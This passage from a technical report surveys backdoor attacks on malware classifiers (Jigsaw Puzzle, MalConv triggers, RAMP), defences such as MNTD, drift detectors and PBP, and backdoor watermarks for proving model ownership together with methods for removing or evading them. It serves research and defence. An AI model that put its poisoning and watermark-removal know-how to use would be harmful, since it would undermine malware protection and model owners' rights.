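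MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), one of the scanners that mostly failed against BadEncoder and BadBone, detects backdoored models with a classifier trained on many practice models, called shadow models. Half of these are clean, and the other half contain backdoors with random triggers. The defender sends the same test inputs to all of them and trains the classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their responses. In a stronger version, the defender also adjusts the test inputs to make the differences as clear as possible.

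Yang and colleagues trained 2,304 shadow models of each kind. They measured MNTD's performance by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows results for the stronger version of MNTD. Yang and colleagues built the simple "universal" backdoor for comparison, using features typical of benign apps.

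| Backdoor | Files | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues | Windows programs | 0.919 |
| Severi and colleagues | Android apps | 0.862 |
| Universal | Android apps | 0.960 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, features only | Android apps | 0.518 to 0.545 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle, working apps | Android apps | 0.514 to 0.524 |

MNTD is quite good at detecting backdoors that protect all malware, but it is hardly better than guessing against Jigsaw Puzzle. STRIP, activation clustering and Neural Cleanse also failed against Jigsaw Puzzle.

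It is less clear that selectivity is the reason. The Cussul backdoor also escaped MNTD, although it protects two thirds of other malware and so is hardly selective. Yang and colleagues conclude that partial selectivity is enough, but selectivity was not the only difference between their tests. For the universal backdoor, they trained MNTD on triggers made from the same kind of features as the real one, whereas for Jigsaw Puzzle they trained it on random selections from all 10,000 features. Limiting the selections to the 2,171 features an attacker could add to working apps did not help, but that list is still long. A better test would compare a selective backdoor with a universal one made from similar features at the same poisoning rate.

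A defender could search for a separate backdoor in each malware family, but Yang and colleagues point out that the attacker could respond by splitting a family into smaller groups. They also suggest removing features that identify particular families, so that all malware looks more alike to the detector. Their conference slides suggest a simpler measure, collecting benign files from reliable sources, which would obstruct the attack because the attacker contributes only benign files. This would be harder for a company that needs uploads to cover rare software.

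### Detectors that read raw bytes

All the malware detectors described so far rely on features that people designed. MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware, learns its own features from a file's raw bytes. It slides many small pattern detectors along the file and keeps only the strongest response from each, a step called max pooling.

D’Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues (2023), in *Lookin’ Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*, tested whether such networks are also easy to backdoor. They attacked MalConv and a similar network, AvastNet. They first trained each network on 500,000 files, then updated it with about 64,000 newer ones, some poisoned. This imitates how an antivirus company regularly retrains its detector as malware changes.

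They began with a simple trigger, a fixed sequence of random bytes. The next table gives the best result for each kind of attack, measured as the share of 4,000 triggered malware files that the updated network missed.

| Trigger and labels | Network | Poisoning rate | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bytes, false labels | MalConv | 30% | 91% |
| Fixed bytes, false labels | AvastNet | 30% | 90% |
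| Fixed bytes, correct labels | MalConv | 30% | 8.5% |
| Fixed bytes, correct labels | AvastNet | 5% | 39.4% |

MalConv already missed 4% of this malware when updated with clean data, so the clean-label attack on it achieved almost nothing. The attack worked better on AvastNet, but erratically, since higher poisoning rates did not improve the result. An attacker who can falsify labels, such as an employee of the antivirus company, does far better. However, the attacks in the first two rows also lowered clean accuracy, by 7.4 points for MalConv and 4.4 for AvastNet.

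D'Onghia and colleagues suspect that max pooling discards the network's weak response to the trigger. They therefore designed another attack, whose trigger is a combination of strong responses inside the network. Many different byte sequences can produce that combination, so the poisoned files need not share a sequence. An attacker with full knowledge of MalConv could make it miss every triggered malware file by poisoning 0.1% of the update data with correctly labelled files. Without the network's weights, the attacker had to design the trigger on a substitute network. At best, MalConv then missed 38% of triggered malware files when the attacker had a fifth of the original training data, and 32% when the attacker had none of it.

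Networks like MalConv therefore resist simple clean-label triggers, but they are still not safe. The gap between 100% and 38% shows how much the stronger attack depends on access that outsiders rarely have.

### RAMP

Xin and colleagues report much better results for an attacker who can only send files to the detector and see its scores. In RAMP, the attacker alters harmless programs, while keeping them harmless, until the detector scores them as suspicious, and then adds the trigger. Utomo and colleagues had the same aim when they chose benign files that already resembled malware, but RAMP creates such files, so the attacker doesn't have to find them.

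Xin and colleagues used 40,000 Windows programs, four fifths of them for retraining. They attacked MalConv and MalConvGCG, a later version designed for very long files. The next table gives the average ASR over five runs. Its ranges cover two versions of RAMP, which alter the programs in different ways.

| Network | Poisoning rate | Trigger only | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 1% | 5.5% | 65.4% to 73.0% |
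| MalConv | 10% | 30.5% | 72.8% to 76.9% |
| MalConvGCG | 1% | 9.6% | 13.7% to 13.9% |
| MalConvGCG | 10% | 26.7% | 37.6% to 45.6% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. Xin and colleagues also mention an ASR above 90% on MalConv with 1% of the data poisoned, but the five-run averages are lower, with standard deviations of about 20 points. On MalConvGCG, RAMP adds about four points at the same poisoning rate, which is well within the variation between runs.

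RAMP's results are broadly consistent with those of D'Onghia and colleagues. Both teams retrain an existing network and find that a simple trigger on ordinary benign programs works poorly. The main difference is that Xin and colleagues also alter the programs that carry the trigger. D'Onghia and colleagues found some support for this approach in their stronger attack, which needed slightly fewer poisoned files when the old detector had wrongly flagged those files as malware. The remaining gap between the simple attacks, 30.5% against at most 8.5% on MalConv, could come from differences in data, training settings and the trigger's position in the file.

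Xin and colleagues also combined RAMP with more sophisticated triggers. Without RAMP, one had an ASR of 64.6% on MalConvGCG at a poisoning rate of 1%, and RAMP raised this to more than 99%. But the trigger's designers had optimised it to fool detectors, so some of the success may be evasion that would also work on a clean network.

### Would the poisoned programs pass as harmless?

The attack works only if antivirus engines still label the altered programs as benign. Xin and colleagues uploaded 100 programs from each version of RAMP to VirusTotal. On average, about 0.5 engines flagged each program, and five or more engines flagged only 1% of the programs. EMBER2024 labels a program malicious if at least five engines flag it, so nearly all of these programs would avoid that label. A company that accepts a file as benign only if no engine flags it would reject more of them, possibly up to half.

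When Xin and colleagues started the alterations from pieces of real malware instead of random bytes, five or more engines flagged 97% of the programs, and the backdoor failed.

There is less evidence that the altered programs still run. Xin and colleagues checked 1,000 programs from each version with software that reads the Windows file format, and all were valid. They did not run the programs, because they had chosen changes that should not affect behaviour. Running them would probably have been worthwhile, because many altered malware files stopped behaving maliciously when Severi and colleagues tested them in a sandbox.

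Standard defences did little against RAMP. STRIP missed every triggered file at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Fine-pruning, which includes further training on clean data, lowered the ASR on one MalConv model only from 95.4% to 88.6%. By contrast, D'Onghia and colleagues removed their fixed-byte backdoors by retraining on a small clean dataset. RAMP's backdoor may be harder to remove, but the two teams used different training settings, so this comparison is uncertain.

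### When unusual files go to an analyst

Malware and ordinary software both change over time, which researchers call concept drift, so a classifier trained on old files becomes less reliable. A company can add a drift detector, which picks out files unlike the training data and sends them to human analysts. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied attacks on classifiers combined with drift detectors in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. The attacker's malware has to fool the classifier and also resemble the training data closely enough that the drift detector does not flag it.

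They tested two drift detectors. CADE uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a file's features into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the features from that list. CADE also trains the autoencoder to place benign files close together and far from malware. It then compares a new file's distance from the centre of each class with the distances typical of that class. A file unusual for both classes goes to an analyst.

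Transcendent asks how typical a file is of its predicted class. For each class, it computes a p-value like the one Tian and colleagues used for benign files, which is low for an unusual file. The score is

(p-value for the predicted class) × (1 − highest p-value for any other class)

Suppose a classifier labels a file "benign", and the file's p-values are 0.6 for benign files and 0.1 for malware. The score is 0.6 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.54. If both p-values are 0.05, the score is 0.05 × (1 − 0.05), or about 0.05, so the file is more likely to go to an analyst.

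Yang, Lie and Papernot assumed that analysts could inspect the 500 most unusual files in a month, out of 6,212 Windows programs or 4,103 Android apps. The attacker knew only 10% of the original training data and designed the trigger on substitute models. The attacker could make only theoretically possible changes, which meant increasing any of 17 features in the Windows data or adding any feature in the Android data. The researchers did not build working files.

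They first attacked the classifier with no drift detector in place. They used the same change to the malware as an evasion attack on a clean classifier and as a backdoor trigger.

| Data and size of change | ASR without poisoning | ASR with poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, small | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, large | 100% | 100% |
| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% |

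Poisoning adds almost nothing when the attacker can make large changes, because the trigger already fools a clean classifier. It helps more when only small changes are possible. The poisoning figures for the combined system therefore include a good deal of evasion.

### How more poison can expose the attack

With the drift detector CADE added, making a large change even larger could lower the share of malware that escaped both the classifier and CADE. The classifier became more confident that the malware was benign, but the extreme features no longer resembled anything in the training data, so CADE sent the files to analysts.

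With the Windows data, poisoning 100 files was enough for an ASR of 100% against the classifier alone, and poisoning 1,000 gave the same result. But poisoning more files could lower the combined success rate against CADE, and against Transcendent when it used an autoencoder.

Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute this to a lack of space in the autoencoder's compressed representation. The attacker wants files with the trigger to be close to the centre of the benign class. But the autoencoder has to keep different files far enough apart to reconstruct them, and there is too little room near the centre for many poisoned files. It therefore learns to place files with the trigger further away. In one experiment with a small autoencoder, their average distance from the centre rose from 1.15 with 100 poisoned files to 2.33 with 1,000. With a larger autoencoder and the same trigger design, the distance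 stayed about the same (0.63 and 0.59), as expected if lack of space is the cause. In the Android data, which has many more features, the distance rose even with the larger autoencoder.

Not every drift detector gave this protection. Transcendent measures how far a file lies from the boundary between the two classes, so it can treat an extreme file far on the benign side as typical. In the evasion tests on Windows data, attacks were much more successful when Transcendent used the internal features of an ordinary classifier instead of an autoencoder. A drift detector seems to be a weak second check if it represents files in much the same way as the classifier.

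Retraining also places two conflicting requirements on the attacker. In this study, the company retrains on the files that its drift detector rates as most unusual, so poisoned files have to look unusual to enter the training set, but the malware that later uses the backdoor has to look ordinary. An attack designed only to fool the classifier does not have to meet both requirements, which is a reason to doubt that its attack success rate would carry over to a complete antivirus system.

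The experiments favoured the attacker by poisoning every file added during retraining, but they assumed that analysts always recognise malware when they inspect it.

### Repairing a trained detector

A company that suspects a backdoor could retrain its detector from scratch, but this is expensive and requires many trusted files. *PBP* (2025), short for post-training backdoor purification, instead repairs the trained network using a small part of the training data. Nguyen (2025) points out in a talk that the defender knows neither the trigger nor which malware the attacker wants to protect, and that the changes to the files are very small. This makes a repair that does not need to find the trigger attractive.

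The method uses batch normalisation, a common step in neural networks that keeps the outputs of each layer on a similar scale. For an output a, the network computes

(a − μ) / σ

where μ is the average of that output and σ its standard deviation, both estimated from data. (Networks usually add a small constant and then rescale the result.) According to *PBP*, a backdoor distorts a layer's outputs into a mixture of different distributions. The method regulates the batch-normalisation statistics so that the backdoored network behaves more like a clean one.

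*PBP* reports experiments on two datasets and two types of backdoor, and says that the method works even against Jigsaw Puzzle, which MNTD had failed to detect. This suggests that a backdoor can be removed even when it is hard to recognise from a model's responses. However, the method depends on layers that decision-tree models such as LightGBM do not have, so a company that uses tree models would need a different repair. An attacker who knows about this method might also look for a trigger that disturbs these statistics less.

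### Use outside research

Researchers planted all the malware-detector backdoors described here in models they had trained or updated themselves. Their experiments show that the attack is possible under stated conditions, but they are not evidence that criminals have used it against a commercial antivirus product. However, a successful backdoor would be hard to notice, because each missed file would look like an ordinary detection error.

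Criminals may find it easier to alter their malware than to plant a backdoor, though. In the tests by Yang, Lie and Papernot, large enough changes to malware fooled an unpoisoned classifier almost every time. A backdoor takes longer, because the attacker has to get files into the training data and wait for the company to retrain. It is most useful to someone who can make only small changes to their malware, or who wants the same trigger to keep working on later versions.

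## Proving ownership of a classifier with a backdoor

A developer can plant a backdoor in their own model to recognise stolen copies. Training a good classifier takes data, computing time and expertise, but anyone with access to the finished file can copy it. A customer might resell a model in breach of its licence, or an employee might take it to a competitor.

It is hard to prove that a suspect model is a copy. A thief can fine-tune the copy a little, which changes its weights but not its accuracy. Changing even one weight changes the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, so comparing hashes won't reveal a fine-tuned copy. If the thief runs the copy as an online service, the owner can see only its answers, not its weights.

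Checking the first watermark for neural networks required access to the weights. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) added a term to the training loss that pushed the weights towards a pattern set by a secret key, which the owner could later use to find the pattern. In *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking*, a patent assigned to IBM, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021) object that a thief would probably offer a stolen model only as a service. The owner would then need black-box verification, testing the model only by sending it inputs and reading its answers. A backdoor suits this because its effect appears in the answers.

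### A secret set of images

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used a trigger set, a secret collection of images with assigned labels. They chose 100 abstract images and assigned each a random class, such as "automobile". The owner trains the network on the ordinary data and the trigger set together until it gives the assigned labels. A network trained independently would match these labels only by chance, so a suspect network that gives nearly all of them is probably a copy.

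Most of the triggers described so far are patterns that an attacker can add to any input. These 100 images have no pattern in common, so the network must memorise each answer separately. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the owner has to test a suspect model with the same images used in training. Someone who learns a few of the images and their labels learns nothing about the rest, because Adi and colleagues drew them at random.

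### Fixing the claim before a dispute

A trigger set alone is easy to fake. A dishonest person could send 100 abstract images to someone else's model, record its answers and later present them as secret labels. The owner must therefore show that they chose the images and labels before seeing the suspect model. They could publish the trigger set in advance, but a thief could then train the model to give different answers for those images.

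Adi and colleagues solved this with commitments, a standard tool in cryptography. To commit to a secret x, the owner picks a random string r, computes

c = Com(x, r)

and publishes c. Later the owner reveals x and r, and anyone can check that they produce c. A commitment has two guarantees. It is hiding, meaning that c tells others nothing useful about x, and binding, meaning that the owner cannot find a different secret that fits the same c. The random string is needed because there may be only ten possible labels. Without it, anyone could compute c for all ten and see which one matched.

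The scheme consists of three algorithms. KeyGen draws n images and n labels and commits to each separately, which gives 2n commitments. The owner keeps the images, labels and random strings secret as the marking key and publishes the commitments as the verification key.

Mark trains the trigger set into the model. The owner can do this while training the model from scratch or afterwards.

Verify takes both keys and a suspect model, and has three steps:

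1. Check that every assigned label is wrong for its image. Otherwise someone could commit to 100 ordinary photographs with correct labels, which any accurate classifier would match. Abstract images pass this check because they have no correct label.
2. Check that the revealed images, labels and random strings produce the published commitments.
3. Send the images to the suspect model, and accept the claim if it gives the assigned label to at least a share 1 − ε of them, where ε is the error rate allowed on ordinary inputs. If ε is 6%, the model has to match 94 of 100 labels.

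The commitments are useful only if everyone agrees on when the owner made them. Adi and colleagues suggest publishing them on a time-stamped public record such as a blockchain. In *SWAP* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), developers instead register their watermarks with a third party, which is simpler but requires everyone to trust that party.

### Four requirements

Adi and colleagues require a watermarking scheme to have four properties.

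| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Preserved function | The marked model is about as accurate as an unmarked one. |
| Unremovability | Someone who has the marked model and the commitments, and knows the method, cannot make an equally accurate model that fails verification. |
| Unforgeability | Someone who has the owner's commitments but not the secrets behind them cannot use them to claim the model. |
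| Non-trivial ownership | Nobody can prepare keys in advance that prove ownership of models they have never seen. |

Unforgeability concerns a cheat who uses the owner's commitments, and non-trivial ownership concerns one who makes their own. Here "cannot" means, as usual in cryptography, that an attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has a negligible chance of success.

### What the proof assumes

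Adi and colleagues proved that their scheme has all four properties if the commitments are secure and the owner can plant what they call a strong backdoor. Two randomly drawn trigger sets for such a backdoor almost never overlap. More importantly, someone who does not know the trigger set cannot remove the backdoor faster than they could train an accurate model from scratch.

Unforgeability follows from the commitments, because a cheat would have to find the secrets behind them. The argument for non-trivial ownership is that the cheat has to fix the labels before seeing the model, and Verify accepts only wrong labels, which an accurate model rarely gives to ordinary images. For images with no correct label, the proof assumes that the model answers at random, so the cheat guesses each of ten labels correctly with probability 1/10. This assumption is doubtful, because images altered to fool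 one network often fool others in the same way, and a cheat could use them to make a false claim.

Adi and colleagues' proof of unremovability assumes that a strong backdoor is hard to remove. They proved that the published commitments do not help a thief remove it, and the rest of the proof follows almost directly from the assumption. They did not prove that real networks can contain such a backdoor, so the evidence for unremovability has to come from experiments.

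### Proving ownership more than once

The owner has to reveal the trigger set during verification. If it leaks, a thief can retrain the model to give other answers on those inputs. Revealing the set may be acceptable if only a judge sees it and keeps it secret. Otherwise, the owner could plant several trigger sets and reveal one per dispute, but a network can hold only so many before it becomes less accurate.

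Adi and colleagues also outlined a method with no such limit. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner could prove that the model gives the committed labels to the committed images without showing either. But a person has to look at the images to check that their labels are wrong.

The owner therefore commits to more images than needed and opens about half of them, chosen at random, for people to check. A hash of the commitments determines the selection, so the owner can't choose which images to open. Each image has a 1/2 chance of being opened, so if the owner cheated by giving k images their correct labels, the chance that none of them is opened is (1/2)^k, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten images. The unopened images become the trigger set. Adi and colleagues did not build this version and left an efficient proof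 as an open problem.

### Accuracy with and without the watermark

Adi and colleagues used ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, and added two trigger images to every training batch. On the two CIFAR datasets, where a batch had 100 ordinary images, each trigger image therefore appeared about ten times per pass through the data. Adding four or eight trigger images to each batch gave worse results.

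| Dataset | Watermark | Clean accuracy | Trigger labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 93.4% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Planted from the start | 93.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Added after training | 93.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 74.0% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Planted from the start | 73.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Added after training | 73.6% | 100% |
| ImageNet | None | 66.6% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Planted from the start | 66.5% | 100% |

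The watermark changed clean accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The unmarked networks matched about as many labels as random guessing would, which is 10%, 1% and 0.1% for the three datasets.

These networks have plenty of spare capacity, which a smaller component may lack. Yang, Sun and colleagues tried to watermark soft prompts, small sets of learned numbers that adapt CLIP to a new task and typically make up less than 0.1% of the whole model. Three backdoors designed for CLIP, including BadEncoder, had an attack success rate below 9% when planted in soft prompts. A BadNets-style backdoor worked on 97% to 99% of triggered images with one type of prompt, but accuracy on clean images was about three points lower than with the team's own watermark. That watermark does not change the model's answers, because the owner reads it from the order in which the model ranks irrelevant extra classes.

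### Fine-tuning and transfer

To test whether the watermark survives fine-tuning, Adi and colleagues gave the thief as many training images and as much training time as the owner had. They tried four procedures: training only the last layer, training all layers, replacing the last layer with random weights and training only that layer, and replacing the last layer and training the whole network.

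Networks watermarked from the start of training gave the assigned labels to roughly as many trigger inputs after each procedure as before. Networks watermarked after training did no better and sometimes much worse. On CIFAR-100, their accuracy on the trigger inputs fell dramatically when the thief replaced the last layer and trained the whole network. An owner should therefore add the watermark from the start.

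Adi and colleagues fine-tuned at the final, lowest learning rate from training. Kurita and colleagues weakened a text backdoor by raising the learning rate, so the tests by Adi and colleagues may underestimate how much a thief could weaken a watermark with ordinary fine-tuning, and especially with methods designed to remove watermarks.

A thief could also add a second watermark and claim the model. Adi and colleagues trained 100 new trigger images into an already watermarked network and then fine-tuned it. The network's accuracy stayed high on the original trigger set but fell considerably on the new one. Fine-tuning could therefore help show which watermark came first, at least when the thief adds theirs to a finished network.

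The next table shows what happened when the thief trained the network further on the same dataset or adapted it to another.

| Original dataset | New dataset | Clean accuracy on new dataset | Trigger labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 66.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 81.9% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 77.3% | 62% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 24% |

A network adapted to new classes may no longer be able to output the old labels, so for the transfers to a new dataset, Adi and colleagues put the original last layer back before testing the watermark. An owner who can only query an online service cannot do that, so these results do not show that black-box verification works after transfer. The three adapted networks would also fail Verify as defined above, which requires the trigger accuracy to be about as high as the clean accuracy. They still matched far more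 of the trigger labels than chance would explain, so a lower threshold could make sense.

An owner may be able to restore a watermark that fine-tuning has weakened. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) retrained fine-tuned models on the original clean data, without the trigger set. This restored trigger accuracy to as much as 100% for some kinds of trigger, as long as fine-tuning had not changed the weights too much. They don't expect retraining to raise the trigger accuracy of an unmarked model, so a rise could be evidence of copying. But to retrain a suspect model, the owner would need a service that lets customers fine-tune it, or a neutral party with access to it.

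Another way to avoid fading is to keep the watermark out of the weights. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, put a separate component beside the network. It changes the network's answer only when the input comes with a valid digital signature, which only the owner can produce. Fine-tuning does not affect this component, but a thief who has the complete model could presumably remove it. The watermark also does not survive model extraction, in which a thief trains a new model on the original's answers.

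### Stickers, noise and unrelated images

In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (2018), Molloy, Zhang and colleagues proposed three other kinds of trigger. *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (2020) illustrates them with a picture of a dog that the owner labels "truck". The table compares the three kinds with the abstract images.

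| Trigger | Example | Assigned label | Can the owner add it to any image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A small sticker on the picture of the dog | The same for all images | Yes |
| Noise | The same random noise on every image | The same for all images | Yes |
| Unrelated images | Faces, in a classifier of animals | Chosen in advance | No |
| Abstract images (Adi and colleagues) | An abstract image labelled "automobile" | Random for each image | No |

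If the trigger is a sticker or noise pattern, the owner can make as many new test images as they like. They can also send the same image without the trigger, as the IBM patent describes. If the model labels that image correctly, the trigger must have caused the wrong label on the other one.

These watermarks are ordinary backdoors, so anyone who discovers the pattern can also make the model mislabel other images. Yang, Sun and colleagues call this the harmfulness of backdoor watermarks. By contrast, someone who obtains the 100 abstract images can only get wrong answers for those meaningless pictures.

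### How many matches are enough

Suppose an owner tests a suspect model with 100 trigger images and ten classes, and requires at least 30 matches. If an unrelated model matches each label independently with probability 1/10, it will match 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The chance of at least 30 matches is

sum over k from 30 to 100 of C(100, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(100 − k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 100. The sum is about 0.000000024, so an unrelated model would pass about 2 times in 100 million.

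The number of matches required to prove ownership should depend on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the chance of matching each label is 1/1,000, and six or more matches out of 100 would happen by chance only about once in a billion tests. The network that Adi and colleagues transferred from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 matched 24. Although this is a low match rate, it is very strong evidence of ownership.

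However, a real model's predictions on the trigger images are not independent. Noise images look alike, so an unmarked network may give most of them the same label. This does not matter if the owner drew a separate random label for each image, because each label still has a 1 in 10 chance of matching the network's output. If the owner assigned the same label to every image, an unrelated network may match nearly all of them or nearly none. If the owner picked that label at random and the network gives every trigger image the same label, the network has a 1 in 10 chance of passing.

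The chance of matching each label can also be higher than 1/10. In *Neural Network Laundering* (2020), an unmarked MNIST network gave the assigned label to about 20% of unrelated trigger images. At that rate, even a model that guessed independently on each image would get at least 30 matches about once in 90 tests.

The owner therefore has to check the threshold on unrelated models trained for the same task. Otherwise, a judge has only the owner's word that the labels were random. Establishing a very low error rate requires many such models. If 100 unrelated models all fail the test, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of similar models would pass.

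Yang, Sun and colleagues examined three methods that look for similarities between models instead of planting anything in them. When they trained two soft prompts independently on separate samples from the same dataset, all three methods wrongly identified one as a copy of the other. One method gave p-values of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, which would look convincing in court. A p-value is reliable only if its assumptions about how unrelated models behave are correct, so those assumptions need to be checked for backdoor watermarks too.

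### Owners who can mark only their data

Some owners want to protect a dataset rather than a model. For example, a university might release images for research only and later suspect that a company has trained a commercial product on them. The university cannot run Mark, because the company trains the model. It can only alter some of the images or labels before release, as an attacker who supplies poisoned data would, and later test whether the company's model responds to the trigger.

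Models that honest users train on the dataset would also contain the backdoor, and anyone who discovered the trigger could make those models give the target label. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) reduces this danger by making the wrong answers unpredictable, so an attacker cannot choose them. In one test on CIFAR-10, two versions of the method made models misclassify 86.1% and 77.6% of triggered images, with clean accuracy of 90.7% and 88.3%. Among images that the models had classified correctly without the trigger, the rates were 85.8% and 73.9%, so the models' ordinary errors explain little of the effect.

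With no target label to match, the owner has to measure how often adding the trigger turns a correct answer into a wrong one. An unmarked model may also make more mistakes when a pattern covers part of the image, so this test again needs unrelated models for comparison. Yang, Sun and colleagues think marking a dataset is usually far less effective than marking a model, because the owner can change only the training samples. The company can also filter the dataset or mix it with other data before training.

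## How ownership proofs are removed, evaded or forged

A thief can try to remove a watermark from a stolen model, or leave it in and keep the owner from finding it. An ownership proof can also fail when a dishonest developer uses one to claim a model that someone else trained independently.

### Removing the watermark

Adi and colleagues' watermark survived fine-tuning at a very low learning rate. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues tried harsher methods in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. They gave half the training images to the owner and the other half, without labels, to the thief, who used the stolen network to label them. The thief first trained the network with a penalty on large weights, which weakens what the network has memorised, including the watermark. This also lowers accuracy, but further training restored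 most of it.

The method worked on all three kinds of trigger tested: a printed word, a noise pattern and 100 abstract images. The table gives training times on CIFAR-10. The fast version lowered clean accuracy by up to 3.7 points.

| Trigger | Owner's training | Fast removal | Slow removal | Accuracy lost in slow removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed word | 166 minutes | 20 minutes | 150 minutes | 1.0 points |
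| Noise | 178 minutes | 20 minutes | 123 minutes | 0.4 points |
| Abstract images | 112 minutes | 33 minutes | 190 minutes | 0.9 points |

For the abstract images, slow removal took longer than the owner's original training, so the thief avoided labelling images but saved no computing time. Adi and colleagues assumed only that a thief cannot remove the watermark faster than the thief could train an accurate network from scratch. Whether these results contradict that assumption depends on how much accuracy the thief is willing to lose.

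The experiments also gave the thief an unrealistic advantage. Shafieinejad and colleagues decided when to stop weakening the network by checking how much of the watermark was left, which requires the secret trigger set. They suggest that a thief could instead use a program that recognises watermarked networks. Their program learned from 294 small MNIST networks and classified 33 others without error. But few thieves could train hundreds of versions of a model expensive enough to be worth stealing.

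A thief may have only a small part of the training data. *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* presents a method for this case, called WILD. It treats a trigger as something that covers part of a picture, and trains the network to ignore such coverings. If x is a picture and x' is the same picture with a random rectangle replaced by noise, the thief minimises

L(x') + β D(G(x), G(x'))

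where L is the usual loss, G gives the features that the network computes just before its final layers, D measures how far apart two sets of features are, and β sets the weight of that distance. The next table gives results for one version of WILD on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows clean accuracy, followed by the share of triggers that still produced the owner's label.

| Trigger | Before removal | With 10% of the training data | With 20% | With 40% |
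|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 91.3%, 99% | 88.7%, 48% | 89.8%, 8% | 90.9%, 9% |
| Noise | 90.6%, 100% | 89.6%, 0.4% | 90.5%, 1% | 90.6%, 0.6% |
| Unrelated images | 91.7%, 100% | 87.3%, 18% | 88.9%, 16% | 89.7%, 12% |

Ownership proofs based on unrelated images were the hardest to remove, probably because these images are not ordinary pictures with something covering them. The remaining matches would still be weak evidence of ownership, because the experimenters had given all 100 images the same label.

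The same experiments tested REFIT, an earlier removal method based on fine-tuning. With 20% of the data, all the unrelated images still matched after REFIT ran at a learning rate of 0.001. At 0.005, only 22% still matched, and clean accuracy was 87.5% instead of 89.9%. The low learning rate in Adi and colleagues' tests therefore probably made their watermark look more durable than it is.

The largest comparison is *How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), which tested eleven watermarking schemes against many removal methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The thief had labels for at most a third of the data, because someone with more could train their own model. The owner and the thief could each choose the best settings for their methods. A scheme counted as robust only if the owner could find settings under which every removal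 method either left the watermark in place or made the network much less accurate.

Lukas and colleagues tested eleven watermarking schemes and found that none was robust. No single published method removed every watermark, but combinations of methods did, which helps a thief who does not know which scheme the owner used. However, they put no limit on the thief's computing time, so a scheme could fail their test even if removing the watermark took about as long as training a new network.

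### What a certificate guarantees

Experiments show only that a watermark survived the methods someone tried. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022) aims for a mathematical guarantee. Randomized smoothing looks at how a network behaves on average when many small random changes are made to it, because this average cannot shift abruptly. For the watermark, the random changes apply to the weights. If the marked network has weights w and the thief's version has weights w', the certificate covers every version for which

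√( sum over all weights of (w'ᵢ − wᵢ)² )

is below a calculated limit.

The certificate therefore covers any method that moves the weights by less than this distance, including future ones. It does not cover a thief who moves them further or trains a new network on the stolen one's answers. Distance is also an imperfect measure of change, because reordering the neurons in a layer may move the weights a long way without changing any of the network's answers. The verifier needs the weights to compute the average, so the guarantee does not apply to black-box verification.

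### Copies trained on answers

In model extraction, a thief trains a new network on the original model's answers instead of copying its weights. Suppose an owner has watermarked an animal classifier by training it to give random labels to 100 abstract images. The thief sends it photographs of animals and trains a new network on its answers. Those answers contain hardly any trace of the watermark, so the new network learns to recognise animals but is unlikely to learn the watermark.

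Shafieinejad and colleagues tested this with 20,000 to 30,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the copy gave the owner's label to 8.1% of images with the printed word, 3.4% of those with noise and 20% of the abstract images. An unrelated network would match about 10% by chance. The copies were up to 3.7 points less accurate than the originals and took longer to train.

The standard of proof determines whether 20 matches out of 100 means that the watermark is gone. If an unrelated network matched each label independently with probability 1/10, it would match 20 or more about once in 500 tests. Shafieinejad and colleagues treat this watermark as removed. Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChainMarks*, count a watermark as removed only if the number of matches falls below a threshold that random guessing would reach 1% of the time. By that standard, a watermark of abstract images survived when they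 trained a copy on the original's answers. Researchers may therefore sometimes disagree about robustness because they use different thresholds.

Lukas and colleagues describe a scheme called DAWN, which watermarks extracted copies of a model by deliberately giving false answers to a small share of queries and recording those queries. A thief's model trained on these answers learns the false labels, and the recorded queries become the trigger set. However, honest customers also receive some of the false answers, and the scheme does not protect against a thief who copies the model file.

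*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020) instead ties the trigger to features that the copy needs. The owner chooses two similar classes, adds a trigger to pictures from one and labels them as the other. An extra term in the training loss mixes the triggered pictures with ordinary pictures of the target class in feature space. The two groups count as entangled when pictures from different groups are, on average, closer together than pictures in the same group.

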